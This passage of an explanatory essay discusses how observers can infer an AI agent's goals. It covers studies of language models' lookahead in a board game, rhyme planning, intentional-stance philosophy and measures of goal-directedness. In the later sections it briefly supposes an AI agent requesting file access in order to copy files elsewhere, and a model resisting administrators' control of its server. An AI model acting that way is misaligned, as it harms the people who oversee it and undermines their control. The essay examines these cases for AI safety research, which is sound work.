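Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to turn each trace into a search tree of every move the player had considered. Suppose a model writes that it could play in the centre or in the corner, and that if it plays in the centre, the opponent might block on the left or the right. The tree then has two first moves, with two replies to the centre move, so its breadth is two and its depth is two plies. To check GPT-5's trees, a person transcribed 140 traces by hand. The two versions had the same maximum depth in 98.6 per cent of cases and were identical in 75 per cent. When they differed, it was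 typically by a single move.

Models that wrote larger trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote larger trees and won more often at the higher of two reasoning-effort settings. Because it used the same network at both settings, this difference can't be explained by better models happening to write more.

The trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.78 plies and individual models ranging from 1.00 to 3.48. Van Opheusden and colleagues had inferred four to six plies for most people. Models that searched deeper also tended to search more broadly, so Chen and colleagues used a regression to separate the two effects. Breadth predicted a model's win rate (coefficient 0.075, p = 0.0025), but depth did not (−0.015, p = 0.82). The p-value is the probability of finding a link at least as strong as the one observed if no link existed. The comparison included so few models that it could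 easily have missed a modest benefit from depth.

### From the tree to the move

A model might write out a tree and then choose its move in some other way. To find out, Chen and colleagues compared four planning models. All four estimate positions with a heuristic value much like the one for human players. All four then pick a move by the Boltzmann choice rule. They differ in the value they give each move:

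- The no-tree model ignores the trace and gives every legal move its heuristic value.
- The myopic model does the same, but only for the first moves that appear in the trace. It ignores everything deeper.
- The full-tree model applies the heuristic at the end of each written line and works backwards, assuming that each side makes its best move.
- The discount model mixes the last two. For each position it computes (1 − γ) × heuristic value + γ × value from deeper in the tree. With γ (gamma) at 0 it is the myopic model, and with γ at 1 it is the full-tree model.

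In the invented chess position, move A looks like +3 but is worth +1 after the opponent's best reply, while move C, the knight sacrifice, looks like −3 but is worth +6. If a trace covers both moves and all the replies, the discount model predicts the following.

| γ | Value of A | Value of C | Probability of playing C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (myopic) | +3 | −3 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | +2 | +1.5 | 38% |
| 1 (full-tree) | +1 | +6 | 99.3% |

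Chen and colleagues fitted these planning models to 13 of the 14 language models, leaving out Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct because it produced too few usable trees. The myopic model predicted moves better than the full-tree model for all 13. On turns where only one of the two predicted the right move, the myopic model was right 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times. In the discount model, the best-fitting γ was always close to zero. By contrast, the moves of people playing the same game were harder to predict without the search tree.

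To check whether their method could tell the two planning models apart, the researchers generated artificial moves from each one and fitted both models to those moves. For 12 of the 13 language models, the method correctly identified which planning model had generated the moves, whichever one it was. The exception was the language model with the fewest moves, 211.

They also worried that the heuristic, which came from research on people, might suit shallow positions better than deep ones. They replaced it with a general one that counts how many pieces each side has in every row of four squares. The myopic model again fitted better for all 13, and γ was zero for ten. For the other three it was 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44. In the example above, a γ of 0.44 raises the probability of playing C to 24 per cent, nearly a hundred times the myopic figure. The finding that deeper moves count for less than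 in people therefore holds with both heuristics, but the size of the difference depends on which one the observer assumes.

The advantage over the no-tree model is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues used only turns on which the move played appeared in the trace, so the other three planning models always started from a shortlist that included that move. The shortlist helped most for language models that considered only a few moves. For those language models, the choice of which moves to write about largely determines the move played.

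The full-tree model is also only one way of using lookahead. Traces rarely cover every reply, so the full-tree model compares lines of different lengths and treats any reply missing from the trace as impossible. A language model might look ahead only to reject moves that have a crushing reply. Its choices could then fit the myopic model better than the full-tree model, even though some of its deeper analysis affected them.

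### The pruning experiment

To test whether the trace causes the move, which good predictions alone cannot show, Chen and colleagues edited the traces of three language models and had them choose again. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph by its role and by the moves considered in it. The researchers then deleted some paragraphs, gave the shortened trace back to the model that produced it as its own reasoning, and had that model answer without further reasoning. They always deleted the final decision, since the model could otherwise repeat it. The table shows how often each model changed its move. A branch is everything in the trace about one first move.

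| What the researchers deleted | From the branch of the chosen move | From the largest rejected branch |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision and whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The same, with depth-1 paragraphs restored | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The same, with deeper paragraphs restored too | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Deleting only the final decision changed the move at most 2.1 per cent of the time. Deleting the whole branch of the chosen move had a large effect, so what a model writes influences what it plays. But restoring the depth-1 paragraphs, which consider only the model's own first move, almost always brought back the original move. Restoring deeper paragraphs as well changed how often this happened by at most 2.1 percentage points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shallow evaluation of each move drives the choice.

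The experiment shows that the deeper text need not be present when the model makes its final choice, but it is weaker evidence that the deeper analysis never mattered. A paragraph that calls a move strong and mentions no other move counts as depth-1, even if the model reached that conclusion by working through the opponent's replies a few paragraphs earlier. Restoring that paragraph would then restore the result of the deeper search without the steps that led to it. A better test would change the deeper analysis while the model is still writing, for example by inserting a reply that refutes the move it favours, and check whether its conclusion changes.

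The first row of figures shows that the models still played their original move on 40 to 68 per cent of turns when the entire branch was removed. The board and the rest of the trace were often sufficient for them to arrive at the same move.

### How different is this from people?

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a single game and obtained the human and language-model trees by different methods. The human depths come from a model fitted to people's moves, and they exceed the depths players report. The language models' trees come from text and leave out anything a network computes without writing it down. Comparing written or spoken reports from both would probably show a smaller gap.

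The people had also played the game repeatedly, while the language models had only the rules and the current position. Chen and colleagues remark that the models' choices resemble those of the newcomers whom Collins and colleagues studied. An observer might therefore predict a language model's moves fairly well with a model of how human beginners plan. But human beginners, unlike the language models, don't seem to work through long sequences of moves and then set them aside.

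Chen and colleagues also overstate the contrast with human experts, whose expertise they attribute mainly to deeper search. In the practice study by van Opheusden and colleagues, fewer lapses of attention accounted for more of the improvement than deeper search did.

The finding does not cover the 13 models whose full reasoning was private, and all the models in the tournament now have successors. No one seems to have published a replication on these newer models. Training methods for reasoning have changed quickly, so current models may well use their lookahead differently.

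Chen and colleagues offer several explanations for the myopia. A network may find it hard to carry values back through a tree when the relevant passages are far apart in a long trace. It may also have learned to respond to obvious threats instead of comparing the positions at the ends of lines. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats did win more games. Finally, thinking takes people time and energy, but models are under little pressure to save effort, so they can go on writing analysis they don't use.

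Language models may ignore distant positions because their forecasts of those positions are unreliable. A language model has to keep track of the board in text and can get it wrong. If it predicted each ply correctly 80 per cent of the time, it would have the right position after four plies only 41 per cent of the time, so it would be sensible to give that position less weight. On this account, the models ignore distant positions because they have learned how reliable their forecasts are, not because they fail to plan. A model with more accurate forecasts should then give deeper positions more weight, but nobody has yet tested that prediction on these models.

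### Choosing a word in advance

Research on the internal workings of language models has found evidence that the models look ahead without writing anything down. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known case in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They separated the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that each tend to represent a recognisable idea, such as a word or a sound. They then gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", and it replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

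At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model tended to end the line on "habit" and changed the words before it to fit. In a sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the next line end with that word in 70 per cent of cases. In the carrot couplet, the intervention worked only at the line break. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model does not always plan or their method misses some of the plans.

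Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic have since repeated the analysis on a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one network to describe Claude's internal activity in words and another to turn such descriptions back into activity. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit, so the researchers rewrote it to mention a mouse, converted it back into activity and added the difference to Claude's own activity. Claude then used the new rhyme about half the time, though some of the lines were odd.

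To infer a goal from a model's actions, an observer needs the model to plan in this way. A writer heading for "rabbit" has more reason to write "like a" than a writer heading for "habit", so the early words are evidence about the last one. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The researchers took second lines that each model had written, removed the first line and the last word, and had the model fill in the missing word. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance. Some of this may come from subject matter, because a line that was going to end in "night" is probably about the dark.

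Maar and colleagues also altered models' activity at a single token by adding the average difference in activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with another. This changed both the final rhyme and the words leading to it. For example, Google's Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" before the change and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" after it. The researchers conclude that this kind of planning is universal and occurs even in models with 1 billion parameters.

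Two other studies suggest a more limited conclusion. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether models use the information at the line break. They trained a probe to predict the coming rhyme from the network's activity there, and it succeeded in the larger models of all three families they examined. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of cases in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models kept using information from the last word of the first line, and replacing the activity at that word did change their rhymes. Some of Maar and colleagues' results may therefore have another explanation, because changing a model's record of the word it has to rhyme with will change the rhyme whether or not the model has already chosen its own rhyming word.

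In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter test for planning. A model's internal representation of a later word must cause the model both to write that word and to prepare for it. They tested Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In a simple task, the models completed sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the correct next word is "an" because "accountant" follows. The smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it. The largest model did worse when the researchers suppressed its features for the coming noun.

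Couplets were harder. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to a new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. Near the end of the second line, these models retrieved the sound of the first line and produced a word to match, which is closer to improvisation than to planning.

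Models differ in how they write couplets, and an observer can't tell from the couplets which method a model used. Larger models seem more likely to plan, but Llama-3.1-70B showed no sign of using a plan at the line break, while the smaller Gemma-3-27B did. The planned word is also only about eight tokens ahead on average in Ma and Rui's couplets.

Planning involves working out where different actions would lead, as well as choosing a goal. The "rabbit" and "habit" features show that Claude represented two candidate words at once. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives some evidence that models consider alternatives more generally. It studied models on artificial grammars, path-finding and ordinary text, and found that they retain information about correct continuations they do not go on to use. How far ahead they prepared depended on the task.

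### How many steps fit into one pass?

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measures how many consecutive steps a network can work through silently, which rhymes don't reveal. It uses a puzzle that allows no shortcuts. Several paths of equal length lead out from a central point. The model sees all the connections in a jumbled order, together with the end point of one path, and has to name the first point on that path. The connections near the centre don't show which path is the right one, so the model has to trace the path back from its end, and each extra point on the path adds a step.

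A tiny network trained from scratch learned to do this for paths that needed three steps. The far larger GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after training on the puzzle. The researchers could not train GPT-5.4, so they showed it examples with its reasoning trace switched off, and it reached seven. These figures are generous because a model passed at a given length if it did detectably better than guessing.

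The limit seems to come mostly from what models can discover during training. Models trained on five-step puzzles could solve some eight-step puzzles, but models trained directly on eight-step puzzles learned nothing. Earlier researchers had taught small networks to handle at least 15 steps by mixing easy puzzles with hard ones. When Xu, Jettkant and Ruis trained models to write the steps down, the models solved 20-step puzzles, the longest in the study, after only 20 rounds of adjustment.

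On some problems, models therefore seem to work out the answer during the reasoning trace rather than before it. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity at each point in the trace, across 12 kinds of task. In one task, the model had to determine whether a digit occurred an even or an odd number of times in a list. The probe did no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, and then it was right more than 90 per cent of the time. On easier questions, the probe could roughly predict the answer near the start of the trace, but it became reliable only towards the end.

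In four-in-a-row, by contrast, the researchers could delete most of the analysis of a move without changing the choice. The difference may come from the tasks. Determining whether a count is even requires counting, but a glance at the board is often enough to find a reasonable move. A trace probably matters most where a model can't reach an acceptable answer without it. If so, an observer would need to check again, for each kind of task, whether their model of how a language model plans is correct.

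### The dispute over whether language models can plan

In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models cannot plan by themselves, though they can help other programs to plan. As Maar and colleagues summarise the reasoning, a network uses the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the problem is, but planning problems can require any amount of computation as they grow. On this argument, the model must be relying on familiar patterns and not on principled reasoning.

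In earlier experiments, language models failed at block-stacking puzzles that people find easy, and a model that solved small versions often failed on larger ones. Futuhi and Sturtevant describe a 2025 study in which even models with reasoning traces solved almost no puzzles beyond a certain size, although the prompt spelled out the method for solving them.

The argument is sound for a single pass, and it fits the limit of a few silent steps. It fails when a model writes out its steps, because each additional token brings another pass, so the total computation can grow with the problem. Futuhi and Sturtevant also point to mathematical proofs that language models can in principle carry out any computation. In their own system, a small model became reliable once it no longer had to find the relevant instruction in an ever longer text, which shows that the earlier failures came partly from how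 researchers posed the problem.

The 2024 position no longer holds as a claim about what language models can achieve. By late 2026, models that work as agents, taking actions and reading the results, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These tasks have many steps that depend on one another, and a system that only completed familiar patterns would go wrong long before the end.

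An agent can succeed at long tasks without looking far ahead, because it can run its code, read the error message and try again. An agent that works by trial and error will create files it later deletes and start approaches it later drops. An observer who assumes that the agent acts efficiently and foresaw these results may mistake the detours for goals.

An observer can't assume that one network always plans the same way. With the general heuristic, the best-fitting γ for GPT-OSS-120B was 0.44 at medium effort and 0.21 at high effort, so a planning model fitted at one setting would have given lookahead the wrong weight at the other.

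## Can an observer infer a goal without knowing how the agent plans?

An observer can perhaps infer an agent's goal from what it reliably brings about, however it plans. Stockfish and Leela search in different ways, and Leela's network can play without searching at all, yet all three would beat most people at chess. A spectator who saw only the results would soon conclude that each was trying to win. If every good way of planning leads to the same result, the observer doesn't need to know which one the agent uses. This suggests a strong reply to the objection that AI systems plan too differently from people.

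### The chess computer and the intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three ways a person playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. From the physical stance, the person traces electrical signals through the machine. From the design stance, they follow the instructions in its program and assume that nothing breaks down. From the intentional stance, they treat the computer as a rational agent that knows the position and wants to win, work out the best move, and predict that the computer will play it.

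In 1971, the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict by following the instructions. Dennett therefore thought an opponent's best hope was to take the intentional stance. Taking this stance doesn't commit anyone to believing that the computer really has desires. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the program, the design stance when improving it and the physical stance when repairing the machine.

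In this example, the opponent already knows the goal. An observer who doesn't know it would have to infer it by inverse planning, with an ideal planner as the model. So under this reply the observer still needs a planning model, but can replace a detailed one with the assumption that the agent is good at getting what it wants.

Dennett recognised that such predictions are precarious. They can fail if the observer is wrong about the computer's goals or information, if several moves are equally good, if the program has a weakness, or if the observer doesn't play well enough to find the best move. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he estimated that the intentional stance usually rules out only ninety per cent of the legal moves, which would leave three possible moves in a position with 30.

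Leading chess engines now find better moves than any human can, so a human opponent often can't predict Stockfish's next move, but can predict with near certainty that Stockfish will win. The more competent an agent is, the easier the outcome is to predict, even though its individual steps are harder to follow.

Dennett also asked when an observer is entitled to assume competence. He argued that if we found strange creatures on another planet, natural selection would give us reason to think that they act in ways that help them survive. Training might give us a similar reason to assume that an AI system is competent, because it favours behaviour that earns reward, but only for the kinds of task on which the system was trained.

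### Radical interpretation

Philosophers of language have studied a closely related problem. W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who hears a speaker of a completely unknown language say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The translator might write down "rabbit", but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, "undetached rabbit-part" fits just as well. Because part of a rabbit is present whenever a rabbit is, the translator can't choose between the two translations by watching when the speaker agrees or disagrees.

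Quine's student Donald Davidson developed this into the problem of radical interpretation. According to *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), an interpreter cannot start with detailed knowledge of what the speaker believes, so they must work out the speaker's meanings and beliefs together. Davidson compared this task to decision theory, which studies how an agent's choices depend on its beliefs and desires.

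Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, widened the problem to include desires. He imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the particles in his body, and must work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis proposed six constraints on the answer, two of which matter most for inferring goals:

- **The Rationalization Principle:** Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, each action should have the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely Karl thinks they are.
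- **The Principle of Charity:** Karl should believe roughly what we would have believed given his evidence, and should have roughly our basic values.

Rationalization alone permits too many explanations. The woman may have turned left at the fork because she wants coffee, or because she wants a book and has mixed up the streets. Charity favours the first explanation if she has walked there every day, since anyone with her experience would know the way.

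The Rationalization Principle applies to any competent agent, but Charity is harder to extend to AI systems. Lewis took his constraints from a common-sense theory of persons, and an AI system may learn from evidence differently from us and share few of our values. Dennett would apply the ideas of rationality, perception and action to alien creatures, but would not assume they had human tastes or outlooks. Assuming less makes the intentional stance easier to apply to machines, but gives an observer fewer grounds for rejecting a strange combination of beliefs and goals.

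Lewis wanted to know how physical facts could determine what Karl believes and desires, not how anyone would find out. Computer scientists have since turned the intentional stance into calculations that an observer can carry out.

### Agents and devices

Inverse planning infers which goal an agent has, assuming it has one. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) also asked whether a goal is a good explanation of a system's behaviour. They compared device descriptions with agent descriptions. A device description is a rule that turns inputs directly into outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent description combines a goal with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it.

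Their examples show why neither goal-based nor mechanical descriptions are always better. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a curve, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. One of the networks in AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, can play well without search. Its goal takes a few words to state, while a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers.

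If the two kinds of description start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the average probability of the behaviour over the agent descriptions, and D is the same average over the device descriptions. Both averages weight each description by how plausible it was before the behaviour was observed.

Suppose a delivery robot passes five different forks and turns towards the depot each time. The observer considers two equally likely goals, the depot and a shop that lies the opposite way at every fork, and assumes that the robot takes the right turn for its goal 90 per cent of the time. A, the probability of these turns if the robot is an agent, is then about half of 0.9⁵, or 0.295. A device description lists one turn for each fork, so there are 32 possible descriptions. If they are equally plausible, D, the probability of these turns if the robot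 is a device, is 1/32, or 0.031. If the observer started with even odds between agent and device, the probability that the robot is an agent is now 0.90. After ten such forks it would be 0.994, because the device description needs a new entry for every fork while the goal stays the same.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on paths through a grid containing four coloured balloons. The devices chose each move based on the last move and the contents of the square ahead. The agents took the shortest route to one of the balloons, with some rate of error. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each kind of description assigned to the path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

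| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Indirect route to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changing balloons midway, if the agent's goal must stay fixed | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| Changing balloons midway, if the agent's goal can change | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path favours an agent over a device by about 940 to 1. The indirect route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it still favours an agent, because a device would have been unlikely to reach that balloon. An observer can therefore infer a goal even when the agent pursues it quite inefficiently.

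The path that changes direction shows how much the result can depend on what the observer assumes about agents. The device description is far better if the observer assumes that goals stay fixed, but the agent description is far better if goals can change.

The small number of candidate goals also helped. With four balloons, each goal starts with a probability of one in four. If the observer considered 4,000 goals, and none of the extra ones explained the straight path, the agent's figure would rise by 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000), from 11.3 to 18.2. The observer could no longer tell whether the system was an agent or a device.

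### A score for goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues measure how strongly a system's behaviour points to a given goal. They represent the goal as a utility function, which scores outcomes as a reward function does. A system is goal-directed towards that utility function to the extent that an observer can predict its actions by assuming that it is trying to maximise the function. The calculation has three steps:

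1. Use the Boltzmann choice rule to predict the system's actions at every value of β.
2. Keep the value of β that predicts the actions best.
3. Measure how much better this prediction is than guessing at random.

For a single decision, the score is:

score = average of log P(action) − log (1 / number of possible actions)

P(action) is the probability that the best-fitting Boltzmann rule gives to the action taken, and the logarithms are natural. The score for several decisions is the sum of their individual scores.

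In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting β is 0.69, at which the rule predicts an 80 per cent chance of going towards the cheese. The average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moved at random would score zero, and one that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

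The score measures the strength of the evidence that the mouse is pursuing cheese rather than moving at random. After 20 decisions like these, the total is about 3.9, which corresponds to odds of about 47 to 1. Doubling all the utilities does not change the score, because the best-fitting β halves. A utility function whose value the system cannot affect always scores zero.

A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, with a negative β. Similarly, an engine that always played to lose could score as highly for winning as one that always played to win. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the score could be made negative for an agent that does worse than chance, and an observer who wants to know the goal has to make that adjustment.

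When the goal is unknown, the observer can calculate the score for many utility functions and take the highest. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a grid where an agent had to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. A perfect policy scored 37.8 for the true reward. A policy that took a random action a tenth of the time scored only 2.4 for the true reward, but 26.1 for another utility function found by searching. The utility function that best predicted this second policy's behaviour was therefore not the one it was built to maximise.

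The likely reason is that the agent's errors differ from those the Boltzmann rule assumes. This agent was as likely to slip beside the cliff as anywhere else, whereas under the rule it would slip there less often. The rule also doesn't account for limits on how far ahead the agent looks. So although the score allows for different levels of competence, it still depends on how the agent plans.

### A won game and a quiet move

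The difference between a result and a single step is clear in chess. Suppose an observer thinks an engine is equally likely to be trying to win, draw or lose. Against an equal opponent, the engine wins 60 per cent of games if it is trying to win, 5 per cent if it is trying to draw and 0.1 per cent if it is trying to lose. The observer might see the engine win, or might see only a quiet move, one that captures nothing and makes no immediate threat. Suppose the engine would play this move 10 per cent of the time if it were trying to win, 12 per cent if it were trying to draw and 8 per cent if it were trying to lose.

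| What the observer sees | Trying to win | Trying to draw | Trying to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quiet move | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| One win | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| Two wins | 0.993 | 0.007 | Almost 0 |

The figures are invented, but a win is typically strong evidence of an engine's goal, and a quiet move is weak evidence. An engine with a different goal would rarely win, whereas the quiet move suits all three goals about equally well. The move might prepare an attack that begins ten moves later, but only an observer who could see that far ahead would know.

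Many moves that each reveal little about the goal can together provide strong evidence, but only if the observer assigns them the right probabilities, which come from a planning model. If the observer misjudged the relative probability of each move by 5 per cent, always in favour of the same goal, the odds would be wrong by a factor of seven after 40 moves. An observer who waits for the result avoids most of this problem.

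An agent's results are evidence of its goal only if it can achieve that goal. A beginner's loss to Stockfish is almost no evidence that the beginner wanted to lose, because nearly everyone loses to Stockfish whatever they want. To interpret a loss, the observer needs to know how well the agent would have played under each possible goal, which depends on how it plans.

Consistent mistakes mislead an observer more than random ones do. The myopic robot described earlier took the street to the library although its goal was the cafe. If it always ended up at the library, an observer who judged only by results would conclude that the library was its goal. Researchers have proved that behaviour alone can't fully separate an agent's goals from its way of planning, so watching the robot for longer might not help.

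### Goals that share the same steps

A competent agent can also be hard to interpret if several goals require the same actions. Suppose the cafe and the library are both across a river with only one bridge. Until the woman has crossed it, her route is equally good evidence for both. For the path that changed direction on Orseau and colleagues' grid, their method ruled out one balloon early but couldn't distinguish between the other three for many steps.

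MacDermott and colleagues proved a related theorem about agents whose actions can affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, as the woman can reach the cafe only by crossing the bridge. Such an agent must appear at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the final one. They conclude that an observer doesn't have to wait for a distant outcome to find evidence that a system has goals. But the theorem also means that an observer cannot tell from a high score whether the agent wants something for its own sake or as a means to something else.

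The highest-scoring goal can also be narrower than the agent's true goal. When MacDermott and colleagues extended the goal on their cliff grid from one square to three, the score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because a larger goal is easier to reach by accident. The best score over all utility functions stayed at about 34. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if it cared only about those.

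These ambiguities matter most when the observer cannot wait for the result. A software agent might request access to more files either to complete its task or to copy them somewhere else. The request would look the same in both cases, and the observer might not learn which it was until the files had been copied. The observer could let the agent finish in a simulated environment, but would then need reason to believe that it behaves the same way outside the simulation.

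### Is the goal only in the observer's model?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that scores like these measure only how well a formal model chosen by the observer fits the system, not an objective property of the system.

Much of Rajcic and Søgaard's case concerns how finely an observer describes a goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just relief from hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. An observer who sees a single run can't tell which of these goals the mouse has, and can always add another condition to the description. Rajcic and Søgaard see the same difficulty in deciding whether a language model is trying to stop administrators from controlling its server.

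They also object that the standard models assume one agent in a passive environment. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Modelling each mouse's beliefs about the other's beliefs quickly becomes too much to compute, and simplifying the problem requires further assumptions about how the mice think.

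Some of their other examples are less convincing. They point out that in a grid with no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese behaves no differently from one wandering at random. But MacDermott and colleagues interpret a score of zero as a lack of evidence that the mouse has a goal, not as proof that it has none.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would settle what its goal is. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to train a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. This shows that networks trained on the same task can have very different weights. It is weaker evidence about whether researchers could find a goal in the activity of a single network, where they usually look.

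The best answer to the main argument is that how well a model fits can be an objective fact even if the model depends on the observer's choices. Once an observer has chosen a utility function, a set of outcomes and an environment, anyone who calculates MacDermott and colleagues' score correctly will get the same number. Similarly, a table's height isn't a matter of opinion just because someone chose to measure its height rather than its weight.

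Dennett made a more general argument of this kind, using pictures made of 900 black and white dots. Any such picture can be described by listing every dot, but some can be described more briefly, for example as "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions. He proposed that a pattern is real if a description shorter than the full list exists, whether or not anyone has found it. Goals are real in the same sense if they allow a short description of behaviour that would otherwise take a very long one. People can also make money by betting on real patterns, which Dennett thought nobody had ever done by betting on astrology.

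A goal also captures something that a complete physical prediction would miss. *The intentional stance* describes Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares. If they don't realise that he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, they have missed a real pattern. An observer can test for such a pattern by blocking an agent's usual route and seeing whether it finds another way to the same result. If the agent does so repeatedly, the observer has evidence about its goal that a single successful run can't provide, and needs to know little about how the agent found the new route.

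This answer does not guarantee that there is only one correct goal. Dennett accepted that two observers could describe the same person differently, make equally good predictions overall and still disagree about a crucial decision. He thought there might then be no deeper fact about which of them was right. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where they are appropriate. In practice, their position is therefore closer to Dennett's than the title of their paper suggests.

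The larger problem for AI safety is predicting what a system will do in new situations. In a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that an inferred goal might fit everything an AI system has done so far and still fail to predict what it does when it faces something new. jbkjr replied that an observer can require the inferred goal to work in new situations too, but acknowledged that this depends on further assumptions about the system's cognitive architecture and how it learns. An observer can therefore often infer an agent's goal from its results alone, but needs to know something about how the agent works to be confident that it will keep pursuing that goal.

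## How much does a wrong planning model distort the inferred goal?

No observer knows exactly how an agent plans, so it matters how much a mistake about planning distorts the inferred goal. Some mistakes are harmless, but others can make an observer nearly certain of the wrong goal, even when the agent has only two options.

### One point now or three later

Suppose an agent can take 1 point now, or take nothing now and receive 3 later. It values both rewards but looks only one step ahead, so it compares 1 point with nothing and tends to take the point. An observer thinks the agent is equally likely to value both rewards or only the small one.

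The observer assumes the agent is far-sighted and follows the Boltzmann choice rule with β = 1. Under this model, an agent that values both rewards chooses between 1 and 3, and takes the 1 with probability e / (e + e³), or 0.12. An agent that values only the small reward chooses between 1 and 0, and takes the 1 with probability e / (e + 1), or 0.73. When the agent takes the 1, the observer's belief that it values only the small reward, which is false, rises from 0.50 to 0.86.

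An observer that assumes the agent looks only one step ahead avoids this mistake. Such an agent takes the reward of 1 with probability 0.73 whether or not it values the later reward, so its choice is no evidence either way.

| Assumed planning model | Chance of taking the 1 if it values both | Chance if it values only the small reward | Belief in the false goal after one choice | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
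| Far-sighted | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.996 |
| One step | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

More observation makes the far-sighted observer's mistake worse. The agent waits 27 per cent of the time, which is evidence against the false goal, but each choice still multiplies the odds in favour of that goal by about 2.7 on average. After ten choices, the odds are typically about 24,000 to 1. Changing β can't repair the observer's model, because a far-sighted agent that valued both rewards would usually wait at any positive β, and this agent usually doesn't.

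An observer with the correct planning model still can't infer the goal here, but can see that better evidence is needed. A choice between the two rewards, both available immediately, would provide it. An agent that valued both would take the reward of 3 with probability 0.88, while one that valued only the small reward would take it with probability 0.27. Both planning models make these predictions because the choice has no later consequences.

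An observer's planning model might also be only slightly wrong. Many planning models include a discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step it is delayed. The discount factor is 0 in the one-step model and 1 in the far-sighted model. If the 3 points arrive one step after the choice, an observer who assumes a discount factor between 0 and 1 gets the following results.

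| Assumed discount factor (the true value is 0) | Chance of taking the 1 if it values both | Belief in the false goal after one choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

A small error in the planning model does little harm after one choice, but the harm accumulates. With an assumed discount factor of 0.1, the odds in favour of the false goal are typically about 2.5 to 1 after 100 choices and 10,000 to 1 after 1,000. With enough data, an observer settles on whichever goal best predicts the agent's behaviour, even if that goal fits best only because the planning model is slightly wrong. Such an error is realistic, since Chen and colleagues found evidence that language models choose moves myopically.

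### Which differences between reward functions matter?

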